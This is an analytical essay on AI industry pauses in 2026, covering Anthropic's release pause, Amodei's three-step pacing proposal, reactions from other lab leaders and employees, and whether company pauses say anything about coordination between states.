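Anthropic's 30 November pause on the general release of new advanced models is too recent to judge. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the company can keep training it and using it for research. If the main danger is AI that speeds up its own development, a pause in releases might not slow that development at all, and would give outsiders less to test.

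### Calls for a slower pace

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious three-step plan in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He argued that AI improving itself "is starting to happen across the industry". Under his plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of progress with each other, and eventually governments would cooperate worldwide. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

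OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Musk posted "Dario is right". But three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, noting that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Outside evaluators might help with verification by telling a government whether a company had really stopped a training run. They would not slow anything down by themselves, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The release did not break Amodei's promise, because he had not offered to slow down alone, but it does show how far the industry was from his second step.

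Employees also argued for restraint, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They have some influence because laboratories compete fiercely for skilled researchers and would struggle if many left. But signing a letter commits an employee to very little, and those who sign are probably more worried than their colleagues. Los Alamos is a discouraging precedent, because Rotblat was almost alone in leaving.

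The pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop important work for a few weeks and still be near the front afterwards. They show much less about whether states would do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after their own failures, which could have driven away customers or brought stricter rules. Neither paused under an agreement with a competitor, so nobody learned whether a rival would have paused in return.

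The stakes were smaller as well. A company that falls behind for a month may lose sales, but it does not have to fear invasion, and it can expect courts and police to protect it from its rivals. A government that believes AI could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage can't count on such protection. The public also had to take the companies' word for most of what they had paused, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American promise on trust.

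A better test would be for two competing companies to agree in advance to stop the same kind of training on the same day, and to let the same outsiders check both. They would need to make sure the agreement was legal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. If one company were American and the other Chinese, governments would learn much more from the test than from any of the pauses of 2026.
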